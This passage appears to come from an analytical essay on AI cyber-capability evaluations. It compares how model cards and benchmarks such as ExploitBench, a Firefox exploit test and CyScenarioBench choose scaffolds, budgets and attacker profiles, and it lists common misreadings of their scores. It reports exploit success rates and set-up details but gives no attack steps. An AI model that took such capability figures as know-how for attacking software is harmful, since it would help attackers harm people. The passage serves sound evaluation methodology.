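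The card also describes several of its set-ups. For ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks, Anthropic used the benchmark creators' scaffold and allowed 300 turns per attempt. It ran the model once normally and once with an automatic message to keep trying whenever the model stopped early. The message raised the average score from 11.80 to 12.61 out of 16. Anyone could write that message, so the gain doesn't depend on help that a novice would lack.

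The material a test supplies with each task also matters. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos 5.1 produced a working attack in 245 of 250 attempts (98 per cent), but it started with crashes that the older Claude Opus 4.6 had already found. An attacker would need to obtain those crashes first. Someone with access to Opus 4.6 might be able to have it find them, but the attacker's budget would then have to cover that work too. The test also left out the browser's sandbox and some other protections, so the 98 per cent success rate is not the chance of breaking into a normal copy of Firefox.

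None of the four cyber capability tests in the card has a human baseline. Anthropic collected something like one in biology for the later card. According to Mowshowitz's quotations from that card, graders estimated that reproducing participants' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, and most participants said that without it they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. These are opinions rather than measurements, but asking security professionals a similar question would take little effort.

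| Evaluation | Attacker | Set-up | Human baseline for hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues, gpt-oss | Skilled in AI, with a budget of perhaps seven figures | Basic tools, extensive further training | None, only an expectation about professionals |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra expert-led tests | Not named | Codex, up to 64 sub-agents, hours given but not cost | None |
| Irregular, GPT-6 Astra | Not named | Tasks described, but not the scaffold or budget | None |
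| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | Described by access only | Scaffold or limits given for some tests | None |

### Common faults

Evaluators and readers often draw a conclusion about one attacker from a set-up that represents another. The invented test shows how this can happen even when the scores are accurate.

| Faulty conclusion | Problem | Better conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| "The model solved 70 per cent, so a beginner could too." | The score came from the six-week scaffold. | "A beginner could probably solve 30 to 50 per cent, depending on whether they can run the framework." |
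| "The model solved 12 tasks and a state team solves 26, so states have nothing to gain." | The 12 came from an off-the-shelf agent, and the team can use its own skills as well. | "We have not tested a set-up like a state's." |
| "Our scores are a lower bound." | This is true for the state team but not for the novice. | "Our scores are a lower bound for anyone who could build our scaffold." |

Statements like the last one are very common. OpenAI writes in the Astra card that its evaluations "represent a lower bound on potential capabilities". That is correct about the model's ceiling, but readers worried about novices could easily misread it to mean that a novice would get results at least as good as the test's.

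Naming an attacker doesn't help much if the test doesn't represent that attacker. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a set of long attack scenarios and says it focuses on uplift for low-skilled attackers. It lists four types of attacker, from someone with minimal knowledge to a state team, and explains how each uses AI, but it doesn't say which of them could obtain the scaffold used in the test. A model that can plan and carry out a whole attack could plausibly guide a novice through one, but to measure uplift, Irregular would also need to know how far novices get without the model.

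Readers can also choose the wrong number from a correct report. Astra solved 9 of the 10 CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 59 per cent, which is the fairer figure for an attacker with a single chance at a live network. Wallace and colleagues, who make the same distinction, estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to reach 75 per cent on professional CTFs. That many attempts might be feasible for a well-funded attacker working in private but would probably deter one trying to stay hidden on a live system.
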